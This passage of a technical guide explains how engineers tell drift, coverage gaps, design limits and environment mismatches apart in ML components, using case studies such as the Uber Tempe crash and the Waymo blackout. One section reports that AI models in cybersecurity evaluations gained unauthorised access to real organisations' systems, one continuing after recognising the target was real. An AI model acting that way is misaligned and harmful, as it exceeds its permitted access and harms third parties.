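An engineer can check whether a model has been replaced by regularly running a fixed set of prompts and scoring the answers, with several runs per prompt and the same instructions, tools and settings. Suppose the answers pass on 270 of 300 prompts one month and 246 the next, under the same pass rule. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance is then unlikely to explain the drop, and a change in the world can't explain it if the scoring hasn't changed. Serving bugs can also change the answers, as they did at Anthropic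 in 2025. Recording the exact model version with every request, where the provider discloses it, helps to distinguish a serving bug from a replaced model.

### Telling drift from a gap that was there at launch

The timing of a decline helps to identify its cause. A sudden change often coincides with an event, such as a new law, product or scanner, and the engineer can compare cases from just before and just after it. Detecting gradual change requires a fixed reference. If the error rate rises by 0.2 points a month, comparing each month with the previous one may never trigger an alarm, although the total after two years is 4.8 points. To detect seasonal change, the engineer needs to compare results with the same season in earlier years, because a single year of data isn't enough to distinguish a seasonal change from a trend.

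A fall in measured performance after launch doesn't prove drift. The recogniser misreads 18 per cent of speed-limit signs on rainy nights and 2 per cent in other conditions. If rainy nights grow from 0.5 to 5 per cent of driving in winter, its overall error rises from about 2.1 to 2.8 per cent. The mix of inputs has shifted, but the recogniser could never read signs well on rainy nights, so the underlying fault is still a coverage gap.

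To tell the two apart, the engineer runs the unchanged component on labelled cases of the kind that fails, sampled at different dates, starting when data collection ended. Each case's label needs to be the answer that was correct on its date.

- If the error rate was already high at the beginning, the fault was there before any drift. A coverage gap is one possibility, and a design limit is another.
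- If the error rate was low and rose later, drift is more likely, provided that the cases are comparable and the data pipeline is sound.
- If the condition did not exist when data collection ended, the failure is drift, whatever the launch date.

Comparing live performance with the developers' original test results is not enough to establish drift. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a statistically significant but modest fall in AUC for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Its developers had trained it on inpatients and outpatients, but the live test covered only inpatients. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a difference in patients that existed on the first day, rather than drift.

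Often nobody kept old cases of the kind the component now gets wrong. The engineer can then look for them in another organisation's archive, or recreate the old conditions, for example by photographing a sign of the earlier design. Success on these cases would be evidence of drift, but failure could mean either that the component never handled such cases or that the substitutes differ from the original setting.

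## Testing whether the model's design is the limit

If a failure has been present since the developers finished collecting data, and persists after the engineer adds examples of the failing conditions, the next possibility to check is that the model's design may be the cause. The design means the model's inputs, structure, objective or training procedure. To test it, the engineer changes the design and keeps the data the same.

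### Four parts of the error

Learning theory splits a model's error into parts that respond to different remedies. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error that any rule could reach with the given inputs, and $R_F$ the lowest error of any model in the class $F$ that the developers chose, such as every possible setting of one network's parameters. $R_n$ is the error, on new cases, of the model in $F$ that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\hat{R}$ is the error of the model that training actually produced. Then

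$$\hat{R} = R^* + (R_F - R^*) + (R_n - R_F) + (\hat{R} - R_n)$$

| Part | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $R^*$, irreducible error | The inputs don't settle the answer | A new input or a better sensor |
| $R_F - R^*$, approximation error | No model in the class is good enough | A larger or different model |
| $R_n - R_F$, estimation error | Too few examples | More data, or a smaller class |
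| $\hat{R} - R_n$, optimisation error | Training missed the best fit | Longer training, other settings, or a repair to the training code |

The middle two terms resemble the bias and variance in Kläs's account of error, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that they are not identical. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), approximation error falls as the model class grows, but estimation error may rise because the best model becomes harder to find with limited data. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) includes a further part of the error, which arises when the learning algorithm would miss the best model in the class even with unlimited data.

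Nobody can observe $R_F$ or $R_n$ directly, so an engineer has to infer the parts from the training error, the error on validation data (cases kept out of training) and an estimate of the lowest achievable error.

In a hypothetical example, a sign recogniser misreads 8 per cent of its training pictures and 9 per cent of its validation pictures. People misread 2 per cent of the same pictures, and the engineer takes that as the achievable error. Doubling the training data lowers the recogniser's validation error to 8.9 per cent, while training a larger model on the original data lowers it to 5 per cent.

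A fitted model does better on its training data than on new data, where it can't beat the best model in its class. If training found the best fit, $R_F$ therefore lies, on average, between 8 and 9 per cent. The approximation error is then 6 to 7 points and the estimation error 1 point or less. The two experiments are consistent with this. At 0.1 points per doubling, reaching 5 per cent would take 40 doublings, or about a trillion times as much data. With 2,000 validation pictures, each error rate has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the gain from doubling the data but not the gain from the larger model.

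This test assumes that training found the best fit, which it may not have. Some of the 6-point gap between 2 and 8 per cent may be optimisation error, and the larger model may have done better only because it was easier to train. To check, the engineer can train the original model for longer, with several learning rates and from several random starting points. If its training error stays near 8 per cent, the model class is the more likely cause.

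The larger model's error rate is still 3 percentage points higher than people's. If its training error is 3 per cent, up to 2 of those points may come from limited training data. Collecting more pictures could then be worthwhile, although adding pictures barely reduced the smaller model's errors.

### Changing one thing at a time

A learning curve extends the doubling experiment to several dataset sizes. The engineer trains the model on, say, 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pictures and plots the training and validation errors. More data of the same kind will probably help if a wide gap between the two curves is still closing, but probably not if they have flattened close together, well above the achievable error.

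This reading assumes that error falls steadily as training data is added, with diminishing returns. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from many algorithms and datasets, disputes an earlier finding that the large majority of curves behave this way. Some rise before they fall, though rescaling the inputs can partly correct this. A flat stretch between two training-set sizes is therefore weak evidence that the design is the limit, and the engineer should train several times at each of several sizes.

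The failing cases should also have their own curve. The extra rainy-night pictures cut the error on those signs from 18 to 5 per cent, but such scenes are so rare that an overall curve would have looked flat.

Another test is to train on the failing cases. The engineer takes 400 signs of the kind the model misreads and trains a copy of the model on half of them. If the copy can't get those 200 right, more pictures like them are unlikely to help. The pictures may lack the necessary detail, as when a 30 and an 80 look identical at 4 pixels wide, but wrong labels, too small a model or a fault in training would have the same effect. Getting the 200 right is weaker evidence, because a large network can memorise that many pictures. But if the error also falls on the other 200, the existing design can handle the condition, and a coverage gap becomes more likely.

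To test whether the inputs are the limit, the engineer adds information that the model may be missing. The recogniser shrinks each picture to a quarter of its width, so the obvious addition is a full-resolution crop around the sign. The new version has more parameters as well as more detail, and either could explain an improvement. To find out which does, the engineer compares it with a control version that has the same structure but receives a crop from an unrelated picture.

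The four parts of the error all use the same measure of error, so none of them includes the effect of a badly chosen objective. Suppose a courier firm trains a model to predict delivery times with the smallest average absolute error. That prediction is the median, so about half the parcels will arrive later than predicted, however much data the firm collects. If the firm needs nine parcels in ten to arrive by the stated time, it has to train the model to predict the 90th percentile. To test whether the objective was at fault, the firm can retrain the same model on the same data with the new objective and count the late parcels.

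### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning can go unnoticed in tests, because the misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer in the test data too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Winkler and colleagues (2019), in which a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good predictor on pictures collected this way, since the doctors may have used information that wasn't in the picture. But the network was meant to help with the diagnosis, before a doctor had marked the lesion.

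More pictures from the same clinics would have strengthened the shortcut, while pictures of unmarked cancers and marked harmless moles would have weakened it. If such pictures belonged to the operational design domain and the developers failed to collect them, the fault is a coverage gap. It is a design limit if the model still relies on the ink after training on plenty of them.

An engineer can expose a shortcut by changing the suspected cue and nothing else. Suppose most speed-limit signs for 30 in the training data stood in front of houses, and most signs for 80 stood in front of fields. The engineer cuts out each sign and pastes it onto the other kind of background. As a control, they also paste signs onto new backgrounds of the usual kind, because the pasting itself may confuse the model. If errors rise only when the backgrounds are swapped, the model has been using the backgrounds.

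Another test is to remove the input that the task is supposed to require. *Chimera* (2025) did this when studying how well 15 open-source vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, understand diagrams. Some models identified the things in a diagram about as well without seeing it, apparently because the wording of the question gave the answer away. *Chimera* calls this the Clever Hans shortcut, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. It rates the effect of this shortcut as significant, that of recalling general knowledge instead of reading the diagram as moderate, and that of recognising images from training as slight.

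*PragMatch* (2026) cites further recent evidence that vision-language models take shortcuts, including relying on backgrounds and on the style of the text. The shortcut a model takes depends on its training data and on whether the cue is in the words or the picture. The problem has persisted since the image classifiers of 2019, but the *Chimera* results come from open models of 2025 and may not hold for the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

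### Equal scores, different behaviour

Whether a trained model relies on a shortcut sometimes depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters, among other things. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

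| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores differed about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its score on distorted ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures.

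The same thing happened with a model intended for clinical use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random start of their final training, yet their results varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The test on the new camera used only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical comparison suggested that the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

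If the training data conflict with the task, as with the ink, D'Amour and colleagues would expect identically trained models to share the defect. An engineer can therefore retrain the component ten times with different seeds and run every copy on the failing cases. If all ten fail alike, the engineer should re-examine the data, inputs and model class. If three succeed, the design can produce a model that works, but the training procedure doesn't select for it. Adding a test of the failing conditions to the selection process may be enough. The engineer then needs fresh cases to confirm the choice, because the best of ten copies will have scored well partly by luck.

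Recent models still show the problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognition system built on a language model with six different seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. For a system with a language model four times as large, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The smaller spread on Common Voice may reflect the larger model, but it comes from only three seeds, and fewer runs tend to give a narrower range.

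An engineer who trains only one model before a change and one after it may also mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the change. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) adapted a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek and found that changing the seed affected its accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe did. Repeating the training invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. However, the model reasoned in Greek with every seed, and the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

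Some evidence points the other way. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models of several sizes and found that models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on four benchmarks. The only two outliers were runs in which the training loss had suddenly spiked. However, an underspecified training process would also produce similar benchmark scores. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models more closely, using the probabilities they assign to each next word. Larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. But agreement was less reliable on rare words, so size may help least on inputs that are scarce in the training data.

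### Faults in the training procedure

A model may also perform poorly because of a training mistake, such as setting the learning rate far too high. Such mistakes often produce no error message. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) tested whether the records of a training run could reveal them.

Jahan took 59 neural-network programs that developers posted on Stack Overflow, repaired them, and inserted one known fault at a time. Some faults came from DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova and colleagues based on real mistakes. The resulting dataset has 9,845 faulty training runs and 4,382 correct ones. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, it records 30 values, including the loss, the accuracy and the size of the parameter updates.

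A simple classifier then had to separate faulty runs from correct ones in programs it had not seen. Using only the values from the last epoch, it reached an F1 score of 0.816. Labelling every run as faulty would have scored 0.818, because most runs were faulty. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, is more informative here. It was 0.150 with the last epoch and 0.227 with a summary of the full record. The full record contains useful information, but even a coefficient of 0.227 is too low for an engineer to rely on the classifier.

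Identifying the kind of fault, given that there was one, worked for some categories and hardly at all for others.

| Category | Example | Faulty runs | F1 with full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Bad starting values | 1,985 | 0.70 |
| Hyperparameter | Bad learning rate | 2,571 | 0.52 |
| Loss | Wrong loss function | 2,148 | 0.52 |
| Regularisation | Dropout rate set to 1.0 | 254 | 0.46 |
| Layer | Wrong filter size | 1,335 | 0.38 |
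| Optimisation | Different optimiser | 1,240 | 0.08 |
| Activation | Activation function removed | 312 | 0.00 |

The classifier often mistook activation faults for optimisation faults, and optimisation faults for layer faults. The second confusion makes sense, because in both categories the typical training loss stays close to that of a correct run. But activation faults have a visibly abnormal loss. The classifier may have missed them because it had few examples, almost all from one type of network.

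Jahan kept a fault only if it clearly changed the program's accuracy over 15 training runs. Comparing repeated runs of the faulty and correct programs therefore revealed every fault in the dataset, but the log of a single run rarely did. An engineer who suspects a particular setting is better off correcting it and retraining several times than searching one log for symptoms.

The dataset does not cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Inserted faults may also behave differently from real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, found that faults inserted before training, as Jahan's were, resembled real faults more closely than faults inserted into trained models. They also note that real programs often have several faults at once. *Deep4ge* has one fault per run, so its scores don't cover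 such combinations.

### Design assumptions in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the system tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

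The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to rely on their observed movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do so only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it also ignored the object's previous positions.

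| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
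| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than its design allowed. The system then delayed its response for one second, as designed, partly to give the operator time to take over. The operator had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and criticised Uber's supervision of its operators.

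According to the NTSB, the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. If the training data had few people pushing bicycles at night, that coverage gap may also have contributed to the changing labels. The loss of tracking history was a design limit regardless, because it would have affected any object whose label changed. More driving would not have removed this limit. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks.

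After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that a better system could have avoided her, but not how much each change contributed, because classification had also improved. An engineer could separate the effects by running the new path prediction on the original, unstable labels, and then running the old path prediction on correct labels.

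### Whether "design limit" is only a label for the unexplained

The term "design limit" arguably explains nothing if it only means that an engineer has ruled out the pipeline, a coverage gap and drift. The research literature gives this objection some support. Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies for *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* and complained that nobody had clearly separated problems of algorithms from problems of models, design and data. They draw their own boundary partly by whether the developers knew they were accepting an inferior solution, which no test of the finished model can reveal.

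The objection is right about diagnosis by elimination, but it is weaker when the engineer can name a design change that removes the failure without any change to the data. The larger model and the full-resolution crop could both have failed to help, so success with either is positive evidence that the design was the limit.

Whether the design counts as the limit still depends on which alternatives are considered. In the illustrative example, doubling the data barely helped, but a much larger collection of carefully chosen pictures might have. Some failures can be reduced by either new data or a new design. An engineer should therefore record which design change worked, how much it helped and which additions of data did not help. If no design change helps either, the cause is unknown, and the engineer should record that.

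## Examining how the component and its environment affect each other

A component with adequate data and a suitable design can still fail because of an environment mismatch, which can arise in four ways:

- Input conditions differ from those of training. For example, the camera sits lower, the light is harsher or the lens is dirty.
- Someone uses the component outside its operational design domain.
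- People or other systems respond to its outputs. If a navigation service sends thousands of drivers down the same quiet street, the street fills up and the predicted journey time is wrong.
- Its outputs change the data that the model later sees. Inspectors who visit only the restaurants that a model picks will find violations only there.

An engineer can study input conditions and out-of-scope use by looking at the inputs the component received. But recorded inputs alone won't show how the environment responds to the component's outputs or how those outputs alter data.

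### Estimating the risk for each input

Suppose the sign recogniser misreads 2 per cent of pictures in clean test data but 5 per cent in ordinary use. Kläs attributes such a gap to data quality, which for a picture includes resolution, light and focus. The 3-point gap is an average and a poor guide to how much fog affects the risk of misreading a particular picture, so an engineer needs an estimate for each input.

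An uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, provides one. It is software that surrounds an existing model, leaves the model unchanged and estimates the probability that the current output is wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

1. A quality model measures conditions that may affect the input. It might use a rain sensor, or a separate network that recognises rain in the picture.
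2. A decision tree sorts cases by these conditions. Each split, such as whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, separates cases with a higher error rate from cases with a lower one. The groups at the ends of the branches are called leaves.
3. Developers run new, representative cases through the tree, count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper limit on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
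4. A scope model collects facts such as the car's GPS position, and a second model uses them to estimate the probability that the component is outside its intended scope.
5. The wrapper combines the two estimates for the current input.

Suppose the leaf for heavy rain contains 1,000 independent cases, 20 of them errors. The observed error rate is 2 per cent, but the upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 3.8 per cent. A leaf with 200 cases and no errors would still have a limit of 3.4 per cent, so the wrapper needs many cases to classify a condition as safe.

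If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, as Kläs and colleagues assumed in their stop-sign example, the combined estimate is

$$u = p + (1-p)\,q$$

where $p$ is the probability of being outside the scope and $q$ is the limit from the leaf. In heavy rain far from any border, $p$ is close to zero and $u$ is 3.8 per cent. Near the French border, where the GPS position might leave a 10 per cent chance that the car has left Germany, $u$ is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.038, or about 13.4 per cent. The car could slow down or ignore the recogniser whenever $u$ is too high. The combined figure has 99.9 per cent confidence behind it only if $p$ is accurate.

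An investigator should have separate logs of $p$ and $q$. Failures that cluster where $q$ is high suggest poor input conditions, and failures where $p$ is high suggest use outside the domain. If both were low, the wrapper's estimates don't explain the failure. Even a high $q$ doesn't establish the cause, because the recogniser may do badly in rain because its training data lacked pictures taken in rain.

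### How well the estimates work

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested uncertainty wrappers on 1,307 series of photographs, each showing a German traffic sign as a car approaches it. They added nine kinds of simulated defect, including rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. The recogniser misread 7.9 per cent of the test pictures. A majority vote over up to ten successive pictures of the same sign reduced this to 5.6 per cent.

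They measured the estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), so lower is better. The table also includes the score from giving every picture the overall error rate as its estimate, so that readers can see how much the wrapper adds.

| Source of the estimate | Single pictures | Majority vote |
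|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate for every picture | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Ordinary wrapper | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| Wrapper that also uses earlier pictures | – | 0.036 |

The ordinary wrapper improved on the overall rate by only 9 per cent for single pictures and 5 per cent for the vote. The version that also uses earlier pictures, for example by counting how many of them agree with the vote, improved on that rate by about a third. This version gave an upper limit of 0.72 per cent for 66 per cent of cases.

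The study also tested a simpler way of combining estimates, by multiplying them. If each of two pictures has a 10 per cent chance of being misread, multiplying gives a 1 per cent chance that both are. Groß and colleagues found that this made the estimates far too optimistic, because errors on successive pictures tend to have a common cause. For example, the same dirt on the lens can spoil both pictures.

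The same dependence may make the wrapper's limits less reliable. The calibration data contained almost 110,000 pictures from 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways. An upper limit calculated as if all those pictures were independent would be too low. The defects were simulated. The researchers did not build a scope model because every picture was inside the intended scope.

Another weakness of decision trees is that the estimate can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. The best was a random forest, which averages many trees. Its Brier score of 0.119 was slightly better than the single tree's 0.122, but about half of the forest's score came from estimates that were too low. The single tree had almost no such error. For a safety system, an occasional jump is probably a smaller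 problem than estimates that are too low. The simulator also recorded the weather and distances exactly, which real sensors can't do.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used real measurements of blood cells from 100 healthy donors. For a network that identifies lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, a basic wrapper scored 0.0029, compared with 0.0047 for the overall error rate. This is better evidence than simulated rain that the quality estimates are useful. But the study also left out the scope model, because all its samples were in scope, and it doesn't show how the estimates would behave for patients with a blood disease.

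None of the three studies tested the part of the wrapper that estimates whether the component is outside its scope. An investigator should treat a high value of $p$ as a reason to check where and how the component was used, not as proof.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A wrapper's estimates hold only while the environment behaves as it did during calibration, and the component may change that behaviour. Suppose the organisers of a monthly market publish a model's forecast of attendance, in thousands. A higher forecast attracts more stallholders, who attract more visitors, so attendance is 10 plus half the forecast. After each market, the organisers retrain the model, and its next forecast equals the latest attendance. If the first forecast is 10, the next ones are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20.

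With a general response factor $a$, the loop is

$$f_{t+1} = 10 + a f_t$$

and a forecast that reproduces itself must equal $10/(1-a)$. The distance from that value is multiplied by $a$ in each round. With a factor of a half, the distance halves every time. With a factor of one, no forecast reproduces itself, and each is 10 higher than the last. With a larger factor, the steps keep growing.

| Forecast | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.2 |
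|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 3rd | 17.5 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 4th | 18.75 | 40 | 53.7 |
| 10th | 19.98 | 100 | 260 |

If a high forecast instead puts visitors off, $a$ is negative and the forecasts alternate above and below the final value. They settle as long as $a$ lies between −1 and 0.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then chooses the parameters that would have had the lowest average loss on the data produced under the previous model:

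$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a case $z$. The model is stable if retraining returns the same parameters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the market example with squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal and $\epsilon$ is $|a|$, so the condition is that the response factor $a$ must be between $-1$ and $1$.

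If the condition fails, some loops never settle, though others may. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single, well-defined lowest point, which is usually not true of a neural network's loss. An engineer can use the theory to decide what to measure, but can rarely calculate $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for a deployed network.

Even after the loop settles, the forecasts can mislead, because they are exactly right at 20,000 although only 10,000 people would have come without the effect of the forecast. While attendance is rising to that level, the change looks like drift, but ordinary drift would have occurred whatever the organisers published. To tell the two apart, the organisers could lower the published forecast from 20,000 to 16,000 for a random selection of markets. If attendance there falls by about 2,000, the response factor is a half.

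*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment on live search engines. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by about 40 per cent. A search engine trained on clicks is therefore trained partly on the effects of its own earlier rankings. The experiment measured how users respond to a changed ranking, but not what happens after repeated retraining.

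### Outputs that decide which data come back

A model's outputs can distort the data collected later, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a city carries out 100 restaurant inspections a month across two districts, and 10 per cent of restaurants in each break the rules. For historical reasons, 60 inspections take place in the north and 40 in the south, so inspectors find, on average, six violations in the north and four in the south. A model that allocates inspections in proportion to recorded violations will keep sending 60 per cent of them north, and more months of data won't correct the imbalance. If the model instead sent every inspector to the district with more recorded violations, the city would stop collecting data on the south.

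Dividing the violations by the number of inspections shows that the districts have the same rate. This works only where some inspections took place, so the city should also inspect some restaurants chosen at random. Their results would show what the model misses and provide training data that its earlier choices have not affected.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights stopped working. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic and waited.

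Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars could recognise the traffic lights that had lost power and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to a human assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment. During the power failure, many cars sent requests at once, creating a backlog, and the delayed answers left some cars standing in the road.

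According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Requests rose far above usual at about 5 PM, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that not all of these stops were at dark signals, and that congestion and other drivers may account for some. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

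A queue can produce this pattern of hours without trouble followed by a rapid breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that assistants can answer 30 requests a minute. They keep up with 27 requests a minute, but if requests rise by less than a quarter, to 33 a minute, the queue grows by three every minute. After an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait six minutes. Waymo has not published its request rates, so its spare capacity is unknown, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country.

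The requests had a common cause. A team of assistants large enough for scattered, unrelated requests may be far too small when one event affects hundreds of cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in a published comment that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Stopped cars also added to the congestion, which may have caused more stops, but nobody has published a measurement of this feedback loop.

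*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight on the day of the power failure, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car was in the way of an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency accepts that the cars' effect is hard to separate from the power failure's, and says its records undercount the incidents.

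Waymo's explanation fits the timing, since the cars managed dark lights as long as answers came promptly. The operating domain included dark signals, so this was not simply out-of-scope use. The likeliest fault is an environment mismatch, in which the confirmation procedure assumed that a human would soon be available. (A prompt answer also has to be correct, which was an issue in Waymo's school-bus incidents.)

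However, the timing doesn't rule out other causes. In late December, the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 PM, so the light changed around the time requests rose. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout had combined with the system's caution at dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Neither his testimony nor the filing separates the effect of the number of junctions with dark signals from the effect of nightfall on each car's confidence. Replaying recordings of the same junctions from before and after sunset would help separate the two. If each car requested confirmation more often after sunset, input conditions contributed to the backlog.

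Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests.

### Evaluations that were connected to the internet

A component can also receive a false description of its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The evaluation's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the test environment had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which models had gained such access.

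The description should have matched the actual environment, and an engineer could have made them match by disconnecting the machines. Correcting only the description would have left the models with access nobody meant to give them, though Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It was judging its own product, and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The mismatch explains how the models reached real systems, but not everything they did there. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.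 A controlled test would run each model in a sealed copy of the environment and change only the description of that environment in the instructions.

### Replaying the input and restoring the surroundings

An engineer tests for an environment mismatch by replaying the recorded inputs offline, then restoring one part of the environment at a time to find out which part is responsible. The recording needs to include the inputs, any stored state, the outputs and every reply from people or other systems.

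The engineer starts by replaying the recorded episode unchanged. If the outputs differ from those in the recording, the offline copy does not match the live system, and the engineer has to fix that before going on. If the outputs match and were correct, the cause lies in what happened to them afterwards. For a Waymo car, a correct request for confirmation followed by a long wait would point to the remote-assistance system. The engineer could then repeat the episode in simulation, changing only the time the answer takes to arrive, from five minutes to five seconds.

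If the outputs were wrong, the engineer restores the input conditions. Suppose a bus company installs the sign recogniser behind tinted windscreens, with the camera tilted. The engineer takes 200 recorded pictures that the recogniser misread and corrects the tint and tilt in software.

| Version of the 200 pictures | Still misread |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 200 |
| Tilted further by the same angle, as a control | 185 |
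| Brightness corrected | 165 |
| Angle corrected | 80 |
| Angle and brightness corrected | 10 |

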